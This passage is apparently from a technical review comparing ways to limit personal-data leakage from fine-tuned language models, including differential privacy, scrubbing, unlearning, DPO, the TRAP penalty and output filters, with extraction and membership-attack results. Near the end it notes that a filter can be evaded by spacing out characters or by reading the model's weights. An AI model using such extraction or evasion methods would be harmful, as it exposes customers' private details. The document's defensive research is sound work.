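The best-known figure dates from 2023, when Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes with ε = 8 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of training records. The privacy unit was one sentence. Besides the human-rights judgments described earlier, they used emails from Enron and Yelp reviews of healthcare facilities. They again sampled from each model with an empty prompt and left out details that the base model could produce. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

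| Dataset | Recall without DP | Recall at ε = 8 | Precision without DP | Precision at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 23.0% | 3.0% | 29.6% | 2.9% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% | 35.4% | 11.6% |
| Health reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Recall here is the share of distinct PII in the training data that appeared in the output, and precision is the share of generated PII that was in the training data. The often-quoted 3% is the recall on the court judgments with DP. Without DP, recall on the judgments rose with model size, from 9% in the smallest model to 23% in GPT-2 Large, but with DP it was about 3% for all three sizes. On the health reviews, DP only halved recall.

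The fall in precision also makes the generated details less useful to an attacker. With DP, the share of details generated from the court judgments that were real fell from about three in ten to about three in a hundred, so an attacker would have little reason to believe any one of them.

The ordinary models sometimes leaked details that occurred only once in the training data, but the DP models never did. The DP model trained on Enron emails produced real email addresses but no real phone numbers, although the two are about the same length in tokens. Lukas and colleagues point out that email addresses usually resemble their owners' names.

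Both memorisation and guessing could produce this pattern. When the privacy unit is one sentence, names that recur in many sentences get weaker protection. Lukas and colleagues describe this as protecting *by whom* data was contributed rather than *about whom* it is. But frequent names are also easier to guess, and a model can work out many email addresses from names. Discarding the base model's output does not rule out guessing, because a DP model still learns which kinds of names appear in court judgments. Fine-tuning a control model on other judgments would show how many of the 3% it could produce without having seen them.

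Attackers who knew more did better against models trained without DP, but DP also reduced their advantage more. On the court judgments, Lukas and colleagues reconstructed 18.3% of masked names from the ordinary GPT-2 Large and 0.55% from the DP version. When they could choose from 100 candidates, their success rate was 70% on the ordinary model and 8% on the DP model, compared with 1% for random guessing. Some of that 8% could come from context rather than memorisation, since a case brought against Turkey makes a Turkish name more likely. Their membership test had an AUC of 0.96 on the ordinary model but was no better than chance on the DP model.

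### Hospital letters

Szep and colleagues applied DP to newer models, with δ = 0.00001 and ε of 2 or 6. On the hospital discharge letters, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model at ε = 6 three times with different random seeds and compared it with five ordinary training runs. They used the true-prefix test and the easier version that also supplies the name's first letter. They counted either correct names only or any name that occurred somewhere in the dataset. These are the average numbers of matches, with the base model for comparison:

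| Test | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP at ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any name in the dataset, no letter supplied | 1,940 | 1,562 | 327 |
| Any name in the dataset, first letter supplied | 9,638 | 9,835 | 7,013 |
| Correct name, first letter supplied | 25 | 45.6 | 27.3 |

The base model, which had never seen the letters, matched more names than either fine-tuned model, so the fall from 1,562 matches to 327 may not reflect a large gain in privacy. Most of the 1,562 matches can be explained without memorisation, and so can the DP model's lower count. The DP model may simply have learned to write fewer names, since the researchers had masked the names in the text that the models learned to produce.

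The last row comes closer to measuring memorisation, because it counts only correct names. The count falls from 45.6 with ordinary fine-tuning to 27.3 with DP fine-tuning, and Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods reduce direct memorisation by only about 40%. However, the base model already produces 25 correct names, so ordinary fine-tuning added about 21 and DP fine-tuning added about two. By that comparison, DP removed nearly all of the increase.

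Neither percentage is reliable, because one unusual run has a large effect on the average. One of the five ordinary fine-tuning runs produced 91 correct names, and the other four produced between 29 and 36. The three DP runs produced 21, 30 and 31. Without the run that produced 91, the ordinary average would be about 34, seven more than the DP average. The number of distinct names barely changed, averaging 14 after ordinary fine-tuning and 13 with DP.

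Sampling gave a different result. In a single run, Szep and colleagues drew 32 completions for each prefix and found 71 correct names with ordinary fine-tuning, 91 with DP and 82 with the base model. The number of different names fell slightly with DP, from 46 to 44. The rise to 91 is therefore poor evidence that DP increased memorisation.

A stricter privacy budget did not reliably produce fewer matches either. In single runs with the first letter supplied, the model at ε = 2 matched 17,405 names from the dataset, compared with 5,624 at ε = 6. Any name in the large dataset counts as a match, so the total mostly measures how many names a model writes, which DP does not limit.

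### Financial documents and larger models

The synthetic financial documents show the effect of ε more clearly, because Szep and colleagues required exact, correct completions and reported several types of detail. The base model completed 9,589 details correctly. These are the changes from that number after fine-tuning:

| Training | All details | Email addresses | Street addresses | Accuracy on the task |
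|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +884 | +519 | +413 | 87% |
| DP at ε = 6 | +412 | +156 | +162 | 75% |
| DP at ε = 2 | −141 | +105 | +129 | 66% |

For email and street addresses, DP removed between 60 and 80% of the increase, and the stricter budget removed more. The remaining increase could include both memorised addresses and addresses the model guessed after learning the dataset's formats. Some addresses may also recur across these repetitive documents, which would weaken the privacy guarantee because it covers one document at a time. The last column shows the loss of accuracy in identifying document types.

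DP seemed to lose its advantage with an eight-billion-parameter model on the hospital letters. In the plain true-prefix test, the base model and the DP model each completed 13 names correctly, and the ordinary fine-tuned model completed eight. With the first letter supplied, the counts were 83 for the base model, 50 with DP and 48 with ordinary fine-tuning. The larger base model was better at completing names, and ordinary fine-tuning did not increase the number of correct names in either test, so DP had no increase to remove. Szep and colleagues nonetheless conclude that DP no longer prevents memorisation as well at this size.

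DP fine-tuning also leaves intact most of what the base model had already memorised. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, by Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), tracked passages that a one-billion-parameter model had memorised word for word in its original training. After DP fine-tuning on other data, the model could usually still reproduce more than 460 of them. With prefix tuning, which trains added vectors and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, the number fell to about 430 at ε = 0.1.

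Szep and colleagues describe DP both as unstable to train and as the most stable of the methods they compared. They call it unstable because settings that worked were hard to find. On the hospital letters, they needed a batch size of 1,024 instead of 128 and a learning rate five times as high, and some DP models produced repetitive text. Once they had chosen the settings, the quality of the follow-up plans varied less between seeds with DP than with ordinary training. Leakage was less consistent, and three runs are too few to establish stability. With the first letter supplied, the three DP runs matched 5,325, 5,624 and 10,091 names, and the highest count was almost identical to that of the ordinary run with the same seed.

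### Can DP training raise a detector's count?

A DP-trained bot may produce more text that looks like personal information while leaking less real information. Suppose a bot trained without DP, and with no access to a database, writes a tracking number in 200 of 10,000 replies, and 50 of those numbers belong to real customers. The same bot trained with DP writes 300, all invented. A detector that recognises tracking numbers would report a 50% increase, although leaks fell from 50 to zero.

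One reason to expect this is that Ramesh and colleagues found more false statements after training with DP. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. A program split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the Wikipedia article. For articles about AI products, 37.7% of claims were correct without DP, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The base model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not measurably improve accuracy on these topics.

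The DP models had learned to write the articles, but not enough of the facts that belonged in them. They also spread their next-token probabilities over more candidates. A support bot affected in the same way would predict that a tracking number comes next without favouring any particular number, so it would make one up. This application to support bots is an inference, because the experiment did not involve personal information or a detector.

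On the German pathology reports, Szep and colleagues counted 265 matches with personal details in the dataset for the base model, 130 after ordinary fine-tuning and 269 with DP at ε = 6. Matches with serial numbers rose from 31 after ordinary fine-tuning to 70 with DP. They suggest that the noise made the model less coherent, which led it to produce memorised or invented details. The DP model may also have stayed closer to the base model. It scored 0.55 on the task, compared with 0.29 for the base model and 0.86 after ordinary fine-tuning, so it had only partly learned the fixed output format that leaves little room for names and numbers.

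Those 269 matches contained only 19 different details, while the ordinary model's 130 matches contained 21. Ramesh and colleagues likewise found that DP models tended to repeat the same false statements. A company comparing a DP model with an ordinary one should therefore count different details as well as total matches, and check how many of those details match real customers.

### Noise levels on simulated support chats

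Das and colleagues used the CustomerSim dialogues to compare full fine-tuning, DP-SGD and LoRA without DP. They trained each model for 50 passes over the data and tracked its loss on sensitive tokens in the training dialogues and on ordinary tokens in unseen dialogues. A good method keeps the loss on sensitive tokens high while lowering the loss on ordinary ones.

With DP-SGD, unlike full fine-tuning, the loss on sensitive tokens stayed close to its starting value. The researchers tried noise levels σ of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the lowest gave the best balance, because more noise kept the models from learning to write good replies. Even at 0.1, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved only a little on ordinary tokens. LoRA alone gave results similar to DP-SGD for most of the training and predicted ordinary tokens better, but its loss on sensitive tokens gradually fell with longer training,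 especially in larger models. Measuring the exposure of the planted ID number gave the same overall ranking.

These noise levels cannot be converted into ε without the number of dialogues, the number of steps and δ. The strength of the protection also depends on where the program adds the noise. In standard DP-SGD, which adds it to the sum of the clipped gradients, σ = 0.1 would make the noise only a tenth as large as the most one dialogue can contribute, so a single step could reveal whether that dialogue was in the batch. The formula printed by Das and colleagues instead adds the noise after averaging. With their batch size of eight for the smallest model, that would be equivalent to a standard σ of 0.8, which gives much stronger protection.

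Part of the difference between DP-SGD and full fine-tuning may come from the learning rate, which was five times lower for DP-SGD. A lower rate usually reduces memorisation by itself, as the experiments on job applicants' files showed. A run with the lower rate and no noise would show how much the noise contributed.

Das and colleagues argue that LoRA might protect privacy because, like DP-SGD, it reduces each dialogue's influence. LoRA confines the update to a small set of directions, and projecting a dialogue's gradient onto fewer directions can make it shorter but never longer. This only weakly supports a privacy claim, because the projection can leave a gradient almost unchanged. LoRA also adds none of the random noise that a DP guarantee requires, so there is no finite ε to report.

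After long training, Tan and colleagues' adapter stored nearly all of its random sequences, so LoRA alone does not prevent memorisation. The CustomerSim results are good evidence about the models at the checkpoints tested, but a company that trains for longer, or on fewer dialogues, cannot assume that LoRA will protect its customers to the same extent.

LoRA also needed less computation, about 0.65 times as much as full fine-tuning. DP-SGD needed 1.33 times as much, plus extra memory to hold a separate gradient for each dialogue. Fully fine-tuning a Gemma model on the support chats lowered its accuracy on a benchmark of science questions by about 75 percentage points, compared with about 70 for DP-SGD and about five for LoRA.

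### The same epsilon with very different leakage

Hu and colleagues measured how widely leakage can vary at the same ε by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Enron emails and Llama 2 on TOFU, a set of profiles of invented authors, with ε between 1 and 16. For each ε, they varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and adjusted the noise to keep ε and δ fixed. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement on unseen text, which ruled out models that leaked little because they had learned little.

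They used three scores, all of which rise with memorisation:

- The **attribute inference ratio** is the share of authors whose genre the model names correctly when asked what that author writes.
- The **adversarial compression ratio** is the length of a secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a six-token prompt produces a 30-token email signature, the ratio is 5.
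- The **verbatim memorisation ratio** is the share of secrets that the model completes exactly from their opening words, much like the true-prefix test.

At ε = 8, some versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 correctly named the genre of over 80% of the authors, while others did so for almost none. This spread grew with model size, dataset size and ε. On the Enron emails, the compression ratio also varied widely between models with the same privacy budget.

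An 80% success rate is consistent with the guarantee, because the guarantee covered one training sample and the dataset contained each profile in four paraphrased versions. By the rule for groups of records, four samples at ε = 8 have a combined ε of at least 32, which gives almost no protection. Even for a single record, ε = 8 gives little protection to a detail as easy to guess as a genre. The result is relevant to support data because one customer's details can also appear in several dialogues.

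Raising the batch size, the number of steps or the learning rate increased memorisation. The learning rate had the largest effect and the batch size the smallest. The estimated effect of a proportional increase in the learning rate was about four times that of the same increase in batch size on the Enron emails, and over twice as large on the author profiles. For a fixed amount of computation, larger batches with fewer steps led to less memorisation. When the product of the three settings was fixed, models trained with a lower learning rate and more computation memorised less.

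These findings conflict with the usual way of tuning DP models, which is to fix ε and choose the settings that give the best predictions. Those settings often involve more steps and higher learning rates. Hu and colleagues instead proposed choosing among the adequate models by the rules above and, if several remained, taking the one with the worst predictions. This method consistently selected models that leaked less than the usual choice did, without requiring leakage to be measured first.

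The spread also makes it hard to set a standard ε. Suppose a regulator tests a model trained at ε = 8, finds that it reveals almost nothing, and declares 8 acceptable. Another company could train at ε = 8, or even at 4, with a higher learning rate and more steps, and produce a model that reveals far more. To find a threshold that is safe in practice, the regulator would have to test many combinations of settings at each ε, and the result might still not apply to another dataset or a larger model. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that ε alone is not enough to certify a model.

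That argument applies to measured memorisation, but a maximum ε would still guarantee a limit on how much one record could affect any model trained under the standard, whatever its learning rate. Where that limit is loose, as it is for common names and repeated details, almost all the observed protection depends on the other settings.

The cause of the spread is unclear. The ε of a training run limits what an observer who sees every intermediate step can learn. Someone who sees only the finished model may learn much less, so models with the same stated ε could have different effective values. Hu and colleagues tested this with a privacy audit, which estimates a lower limit on the effective ε by planting canaries and comparing the model's loss on them with its loss on canaries it never saw. The estimates varied between models but were almost unrelated to the memorisation scores (rank correlation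 −0.13). Either the audit is too weak to detect the differences in effective ε, or those differences do not explain the spread.

Their stated values of ε may also be somewhat too low. Like many researchers, they calculated the guarantee for independently sampled batches but trained on shuffled ones. This does not explain the wide spread, since they used the same procedure for all the models.

### Membership tests from epsilon 0.1 to 100

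Marek and colleagues also ran membership tests on DP versions of full fine-tuning, last-layer fine-tuning, LoRA and prefix tuning, mainly on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They chose Pythia because its original training data is public, which let them compare fine-tuning data that resembled it with data that did not.

In the stronger of two attacks, the attacker trains a second model in the same way on different records from the same source and compares the two models' probabilities for a record. In the weaker attack, the attacker compares the fine-tuned model with the public base model. These are the average AUCs over the four training methods:

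| Attack | Fine-tuning data | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second trained model | Similar to the original training data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Second trained model | Different from it | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Public base model | Similar to the original training data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Public base model | Different from it | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Without DP, the attacks distinguished training records from other records almost perfectly. At ε = 8, their success depended mainly on what the attacker had access to. An attacker with only the public base model did little better than chance, but one who could train a comparison model on similar records still had a considerable advantage. A former employee with old support transcripts might be able to train such a model.

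Fine-tuning data that resembled the base model's original training data was generally more exposed, whether or not the base model had seen those exact records. SAMSum, a set of messenger-style conversations and the dataset closest to support chats, did not resemble that training data. With LoRA, the AUC of the stronger attack on SAMSum fell from 0.86 without DP to 0.69 at ε = 8 and 0.50 at ε = 0.1. With only the last layer fine-tuned, the AUC was still 0.98 at ε = 8.

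The scores at ε = 0.1 are too high to take at face value. Consider one record that was in the training data and another that was not, with chance deciding which was which. Exchanging them changes two records, so it can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22, if we ignore the tiny δ. An attacker could therefore pick the right record at most

1.22 / (1 + 1.22) ≈ 55%

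of the time. The AUC is the average of this success rate over many pairs, so it should not exceed about 0.55. The stronger attack averaged 0.61 and 0.64, and reached 0.80 for full fine-tuning on computer code. Something other than memorisation within the stated guarantee must have contributed, such as a difference between the two groups of records, an attack tuned on the same records used to score it, or training that did not achieve the stated ε. The weaker attack's scores are consistent with the limit.

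This matters because Marek and colleagues recommend budgets below 0.1 for practical protection. The scores at ε = 8 support caution about that budget, but any bias that inflated the results at ε = 0.1 may have inflated those scores too. The canary test at ε = 0.1 is more reassuring, since the average exposure was about 1.44 bits, the same as the average for a canary with a random rank.

DP with LoRA usually leaked less than DP with full fine-tuning at the same prediction quality. On computer code at ε = 8, the two models predicted unseen text equally well, but the stronger attack had an AUC of 0.60 against the LoRA model and 0.83 against the fully fine-tuned one. The training method again changed the measured risk without changing the guarantee, since both models had the same ε.

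In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) found very little leakage at much larger privacy budgets. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA and DP at ε of 10, 50 and 100, then ran ten membership tests, which gave AUCs from 0.50 to 0.54. Their own test puts a related example in the prompt and measures how much more probable the correct response becomes. A response the model trained on should gain little, because the model already predicts it well.

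At ε = 100, the formal guarantee provides almost no protection, since e^100 has 44 digits, so it does not explain the low AUCs. The noise may still have been enough to defeat these tests, or the model may have learned too little to reveal much. Lu and colleagues trained for only three passes at a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate that Szep and colleagues used with DP on the hospital letters. Their comparison of privacy budgets does not include the same model trained without DP. A company can measure how much its own DP training contributes by training a second model with identical settings but without clipping or noise, and running the same tests on both.

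## How do other protections compare, and what does each cost?

The main cost of DP is a model that does its job less well. Szep and colleagues measured this on three tasks with a one-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Task | Training records | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP at ε = 6 | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify financial documents | 27,636 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 84% |
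| Extract fields from pathology reports | 2,041 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 46% |
| Write follow-up plans from hospital letters | about 21,000 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 91% |

The scores in different rows are not comparable, because the first is accuracy, the second is F1, and the third measures how close a plan is in meaning to the one in the original letter.

The smallest dataset lost the most, as expected from the arithmetic of DP-SGD. With σ = 4, as in the earlier example, the typical noise is about four times the largest total push that one dialogue can give the weights. Suppose 1% of a shop's dialogues are about broken items. If the shop has 5,000 dialogues, 50 of them teach the bot how to handle breakages, and their combined push can reach 12.5 times the noise. If it has 500, only five do, and their combined push can reach only 1.25 times the noise. The same ε therefore harms a small company's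 bot much more than a large one's. The three tasks also differ in other ways, so the table alone would be weak evidence for this effect.

DP also changes the training process. For the financial documents, Szep and colleagues raised the batch size from 8 to 2,048, because averaging over more records reduces the noise in each update. One pass through the data then gave about 13 updates instead of about 3,450, and they raised the learning rate fifty-fold. A company has to find settings like these by trial and error. DP-SGD also computes a separate gradient for each record, so it used about a third more computing resources than full fine-tuning in measurements by Das and colleagues.

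### Scrubbing before training

If a detector removes a tracking number from the training data, the model cannot memorise it during fine-tuning, so no attack can recover it from that source. Removal does not protect numbers that the detector misses.

Furukawa and Oprea scrubbed their medical and legal chats with Presidio, then measured what it caught and how scrubbing affected the models' usefulness. They did not attack the models trained on scrubbed chats, so they did not measure how much those models leak. They cite an earlier finding by Lukas and colleagues that models trained on scrubbed text still leak at a non-trivial rate.

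If Presidio were used to scrub these chats, the 38% of locations it missed would stay in the training data. It also mistook some medication quantities for dates, so a medical bot would be trained on placeholders instead of those doses. Furukawa and Oprea conclude that scrubbing can leave personal details behind and remove harmless text, which affects how useful the model is.

Scrubbing changes what a bot writes, even when it removes all personal information. After Szep and colleagues trained their model on masked follow-up plans, the number of placeholders in its test output rose from 1,788 to 4,507. A support bot trained on scrubbed chats might tell a customer that the tracking number is TRACKING_NUMBER. A program can replace the placeholder with the right value from the order database, which is a safer source than the model.

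*Data Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning on Call Transcripts* (Zhang, Paling and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on real business calls by the communications company Dialpad. The researchers scrubbed transcripts using Google's detector, a list of known customers and companies, and patterns for digits and for words spelled aloud, such as A-L-P-H-A. They numbered the placeholders, so the model could still tell the people in a call apart.

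A review team that included engineers and privacy lawyers searched 200 scrubbed calls and found leftover personal information in 19 of them (9.5%), but could not identify anyone from it. In a separate check, the study's annotators ignored internal order numbers that the detector had missed, because the researchers did not consider them identifying. A company that treats order numbers as personal information could not rely on that check.

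The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 13,000 company conversations and 59,000 outside samples. Reviewers found no personal information in 400 of its outputs, so by the earlier rule for zero hits, the upper limit on the rate is about 0.75%. The test was easy because the model was summarising and classifying calls that had themselves been scrubbed, and nobody tried to extract personal information. The model scored higher than GPT-4 on all four tasks, but without a version trained on unscrubbed calls, we can't tell how much scrubbing lowered its scores.

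### When the same detector cleans and checks

Many companies would use the same detector to scrub the training data and to look for leaks in the finished model. This makes scrubbing look more effective than it is, because the personal details left in the data are the ones the detector cannot detect.

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 personal details, and a model trained on the raw data leaks 5% of them, or 500. Scrubbing the data with a detector that has 80% recall leaves 2,000 details. If a model trained on the scrubbed data also leaks 5% of the details that remain, it leaks 100, a true reduction of 80%.

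The company checks both models with the same detector. The detector finds 400 of the first model's 500 leaks. It may find none of the second model's 100, because each is of a kind it missed in the first model. The audit would then show a fall from 400 leaks to zero, when the actual fall was from 500 to 100.

The usual correction, dividing the detector's count by its recall, does not fix this. The detector may catch a few of the leaked details that survived scrubbing, since the words around them have changed. If it catches 10 of 100, dividing by its 80% recall on the original data gives an estimate of 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 leaks. The estimate is too low because the detector's recall on the details that survived scrubbing is only 10%.

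A better detector misses fewer personal details. In *Support Ticket Anonymization*, Raffetseder, Weilguny and colleagues (2025) combined fixed patterns with several name-recognition models, some of which they had trained on text from the same domain, and reached a recall above 97%. In the example, this would leave 300 details and about 15 leaks, and the same detector could still detect none of those leaks.

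The leakage test by Batan Arachchige and colleagues has a version of this problem. They used spaCy and some patterns to clean the text they used to make attack prompts, then used spaCy again to find sensitive details in the model's answers. A detail in a form spaCy doesn't recognise could stay in the prompts and go uncounted in the answers.

A company can avoid the problem by planting canaries in the raw data before scrubbing it, counting how many remain afterwards, and searching the model's outputs for those.

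### Adding noise only where a detector finds something

Most of a support dialogue is harmless, so adding noise to everything seems wasteful. Selective DP protects only the sensitive parts, and Shi and colleagues built CustomerSim to test it. In *SA-ADP*, Etuk and Matrawy (2025) propose also varying the noise according to how sensitive each detail is.

In SA-ADP, a Llama 3 model first marks the personal details in the training data. The program then gives each type of detail a score between 0 and 1:

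score = 0.4 · rarity + 0.3 · linkability + 0.3 · legal status

Rarity is 1 minus the type's share of all the details found. A language model sets each of the other two terms to 0 or 1 by classifying whether the type can be linked to other details and whether privacy law covers it. If order numbers make up 10% of the details and are classified as linkable but not covered by law, they score 0.36 + 0.3 = 0.66. Tokens that score above 0.5 get a noise multiplier of 3, other marked tokens get 2, and unmarked tokens get none.

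Etuk and Matrawy fine-tuned GPT-2 on CustomerSim this way. Its perplexity was 1.18, the same as without DP, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 85%. Standard DP-SGD raised perplexity to 1.38 with a noise multiplier of 2 and to 1.51 with 3. The gap between DP-SGD and the other two was much larger on Wikipedia text, where accuracy was 63% without DP, 61% with SA-ADP and at best 38% with DP-SGD.

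The stated ε on CustomerSim was 0.64 for SA-ADP and 1.53 for DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 3. These values must refer to different protections, because otherwise the lower ε would mean that SA-ADP protects the whole dialogue better. It can't, since it never adds more noise to a token than that DP-SGD run does, and it adds none to most tokens.

SA-ADP's guarantee depends on the detector. If Llama 3 fails to mark 843-58572-7002, the program adds no noise to that number's gradient, and the stated ε does not limit how well the model memorises it. Even correct marking may not be enough, because the program adds no noise to the gradient for a harmless word such as "dispatched", which also depends on the name and order number earlier in the dialogue. An extraction test could show whether this matters in practice, but Etuk and Matrawy report only ε, accuracy and perplexity.

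### Training a finished model to forget or withhold

Unlearning and preference training start from a model that may already have memorised personal details. They suit a company that discovers a leak and doesn't want to redo the training.

Szep and colleagues used an unlearning method called UnDial. At each token of a name, it lowers the raw score the model gives the correct token, then trains the model towards the altered prediction. Lowering the score by 5 divides the token's odds by about 150, so a probability of 90% falls to about 6%.

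For preference training, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of texts. They made 5,636 pairs from the hospital letters, each containing a passage from the training data and the same passage with personal details masked. DPO makes the masked version more probable relative to the original. The researchers also added an instruction to withhold all personal information.

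Both methods need labels that show where the personal details are. If a detector supplies the labels, the model never learns to forget or withhold the details the detector missed.

These are the results on the hospital letters, from one training run per method and model size. The sampled counts come from 32 completions per prefix:

| Training | 1B model: correct names, sampled | 8B model: correct names, sampled | 8B model: correct names, first letter supplied | 8B model: task score |
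|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82 | 478 | 83 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71 | 226 | 48 | 0.74 |
| DP at ε = 6 | 91 | 264 | 50 | 0.72 |
| UnDial | 43 | 202 | 51 | 0.64 |
| DPO | 42 | 14 | 3 | 0.70 |

The largest reduction in the study came from using DPO on the eight-billion-parameter model. The sampled count fell by 94% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while the task score fell by only 0.04. UnDial barely reduced leakage at that size and lowered the model's usefulness more than DPO did.

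The base model got 478 names right without having seen the letters, so DPO must have suppressed correct guesses as well as any memorised names. It seems to have taught the model not to write names. This helps a company that wants fewer names in its bot's replies, but it doesn't show that the model has lost what it stored.

A different prompt can also undo the effect. With the plain prefix, DPO reduced the one-billion-parameter model's matches with any name in the dataset from 1,604 to 1,163. When the researchers told the model to recover its training text, the DPO version produced 45,124 matches and the ordinary version 46,186. Most of these were probably names repeated from the prompts, but the comparison shows that a model trained to withhold names in one setting may write them freely in another. Szep and colleagues report it only for the smaller model, so it is unknown whether DPO's much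 larger effect at eight billion parameters would persist better under a different prompt.

The names used for unlearning with UnDial did not overlap with the names in the extraction test, so the results measure whether unlearning some names also protects others. This is a harder test than a company would usually set, and a company that unlearned the specific details it was worried about might get better results. But Chen and colleagues recovered unlearned details by fine-tuning on a few examples, so lower counts after unlearning don't prove that the details are gone.

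Results on the smaller model are less impressive when averaged over five runs. With greedy decoding and the first letter supplied, the model completed 29 names correctly with UnDial and 31 with DPO. After ordinary fine-tuning it completed 45.6, or about 34 if one unusual run is excluded.

The effect also depends on the type of detail. On the financial documents, DPO cut the number of correctly completed street addresses from 990 to 295, but email addresses only from 2,695 to 2,586. The paper gives two different counts for names after UnDial, 2,717 and 4,031. The count after ordinary fine-tuning was 3,601, so UnDial either reduced it by 25% or increased it by 12%.

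Two attempts to combine methods failed. Szep and colleagues applied UnDial's loss during fine-tuning instead of afterwards, and on the hospital letters the number of names the model got right when given the first letter rose from 91 to 6,841. Applying DPO to a DP-trained model gave 107 correct names in the sampling test, more than either method alone.

### Penalising a lead over a reference model

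TRAP is the training penalty that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built from their TRA score. It needs no labels, but it does need a reference model trained on the other half of the data. While the target model trains, the program compares the two models' probabilities for the correct token and adds a penalty wherever the target is ahead:

loss per token = −log p_target + w · max(0, log p_target − log p_reference − τ)

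Here w is the strength of the penalty and τ is the lead the target may have before the penalty applies, normally zero.

Suppose the target gives the next character of AGZIM5T6KL a probability of 0.04, and the reference, which has learned only the format, gives it 1/36, or about 0.028. The target's probability is higher, so the penalty applies. If w is 1, the penalty exactly cancels the ordinary gradient and the model stops learning that character. If w is larger, training lowers the probability again. The phrase "your tracking number is" gets little or no penalty, because the reference has learned it from other dialogues.

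Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared TRAP with DP, LoRA and about a dozen other methods. They stopped every model at its lowest validation loss, so TRAP had to improve on early stopping. They judged each model by the worst of its four memorisation scores.

The clearest case was the mixture with 20 random "favourite numbers", which early stopping had failed to protect. With TRAP, these numbers were almost as hard to tell from unseen ones as they were with an untrained model, and the loss on held-out text rose by only a few thousandths. DP came near the same level of protection only at privacy budgets where the held-out loss was several times higher. At its loosest budget, DP leaked as much as the largest LoRA adapter.

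The researchers attribute the difference to how each method chooses what to suppress. DP-SGD applies the same clipping and noise to every record, whether a large gradient comes from someone's phone number or from a difficult but useful pattern. TRAP acts only where the reference model predicts the text less well than the model being trained. Common remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, barely changed memorisation. LoRA worked well on the student essays, and LoRA with TRAP was the best combination there.

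Comparing against the reference increases computation by up to a third, on top of training the reference. The finished model also learns from only half of the data. It still balanced memorisation and usefulness better than the other methods did with all of the data, but a company with 500 dialogues may not want to give up 250. The company would also have to split the data by customer, as with TRA.

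TRAP, like UnDial and DPO, has no formal guarantee. Its penalty discourages the target from giving any token a higher probability than the reference does, but does not prevent it. If it did, the target could not give a whole tracking number a higher probability than the reference either. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to TRAP by training comparison models. Training such models was the stronger of the two attacks that Marek and colleagues used on DP models.

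### Filtering replies

An output filter checks a model's replies before the user sees them, without changing the model. Batan Arachchige and colleagues built CTIGuardian, a screening system for models fine-tuned on reports of cyberattacks, and compared it with Presidio on two Llama 2 models.

With GPT-4o mini as the screening model, the share of email addresses in the training data that leaked fell from 13.6% to zero on one dataset, and the share of software versions fell from 19.4% to 6.7%. Across five types of detail, the filter removed an average of 92% of leaks on that dataset and 94% on the other. With the open-weight model Mistral-7B, the reductions were 73% and 71%. Some of these apparent leaks may have been guesses, since common port numbers such as 80 appear in many records.

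Presidio missed more items of every type. It handled standard email and IP addresses well but did poorly on port numbers and software versions, even though the researchers had written extra patterns for them. It also missed disguised addresses such as 192(.)168. It changed the text less, partly because it removed less.

CTIGuardian added about 2.3 seconds to each query and would cost about eight dollars per 100,000 queries, at 0.008 cents each. Wrong refusals are probably the bigger drawback. The researchers checked 1,000 prompts from each of the two datasets by hand and found that GPT-4o mini had refused 1.6% of the harmless ones in one dataset and 10% in the other.

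A support bot cannot remove every tracking number, because customers such as Patrick Schug need to see their own. Its filter would have to look up each number and check that it belongs to the logged-in customer. This lookup is more reliable than any detector, but it works only for details the company has on file.

The memorised detail stays in the model's weights, so anyone who obtains a copy of the model or can read its token probabilities bypasses the filter. A user might also get past it by asking for a tracking number with a full stop after each character. If the company later uses the same model in another product without the filter, the leak returns. The advantage of a filter is that a company can add one the day it discovers a leak and retrain the model later.

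The following results come from different models, datasets and tests, so they do not rank the methods:

| Method | What it needs | Formal guarantee | Measured result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | A privacy unit and a budget | Yes, per unit, at the stated ε and δ | Removed 60 to 80% of the increase in recovered email and street addresses on financial documents | Lost 9 to 54% of the gain from fine-tuning at ε = 6; about a third more computation |
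| Scrubbing | A detector with high recall | None | 9.5% of 200 scrubbed calls still contained some personal information | Harmless text removed; placeholders in replies |
| Selective DP (SA-ADP) | A detector that marks every sensitive token | At most for the marked tokens | No extraction test | Almost no loss of accuracy on simulated support chats |
| UnDial | Labelled details to forget | None | Sampled names fell from 71 to 43 in a 1B model and from 226 to 202 in an 8B model | Task score fell from 0.74 to 0.64 in the 8B model |
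| DPO | Pairs of masked and unmasked passages | None | Sampled names fell from 71 to 42 in a 1B model and from 226 to 14 in an 8B model | Task score fell from 0.74 to 0.70 in the 8B model |
| TRAP | A reference model trained on the other half of the data | None | Brought the memorisation of 20 rare secrets close to the level of an untrained model | Half the training data; a second model to train |
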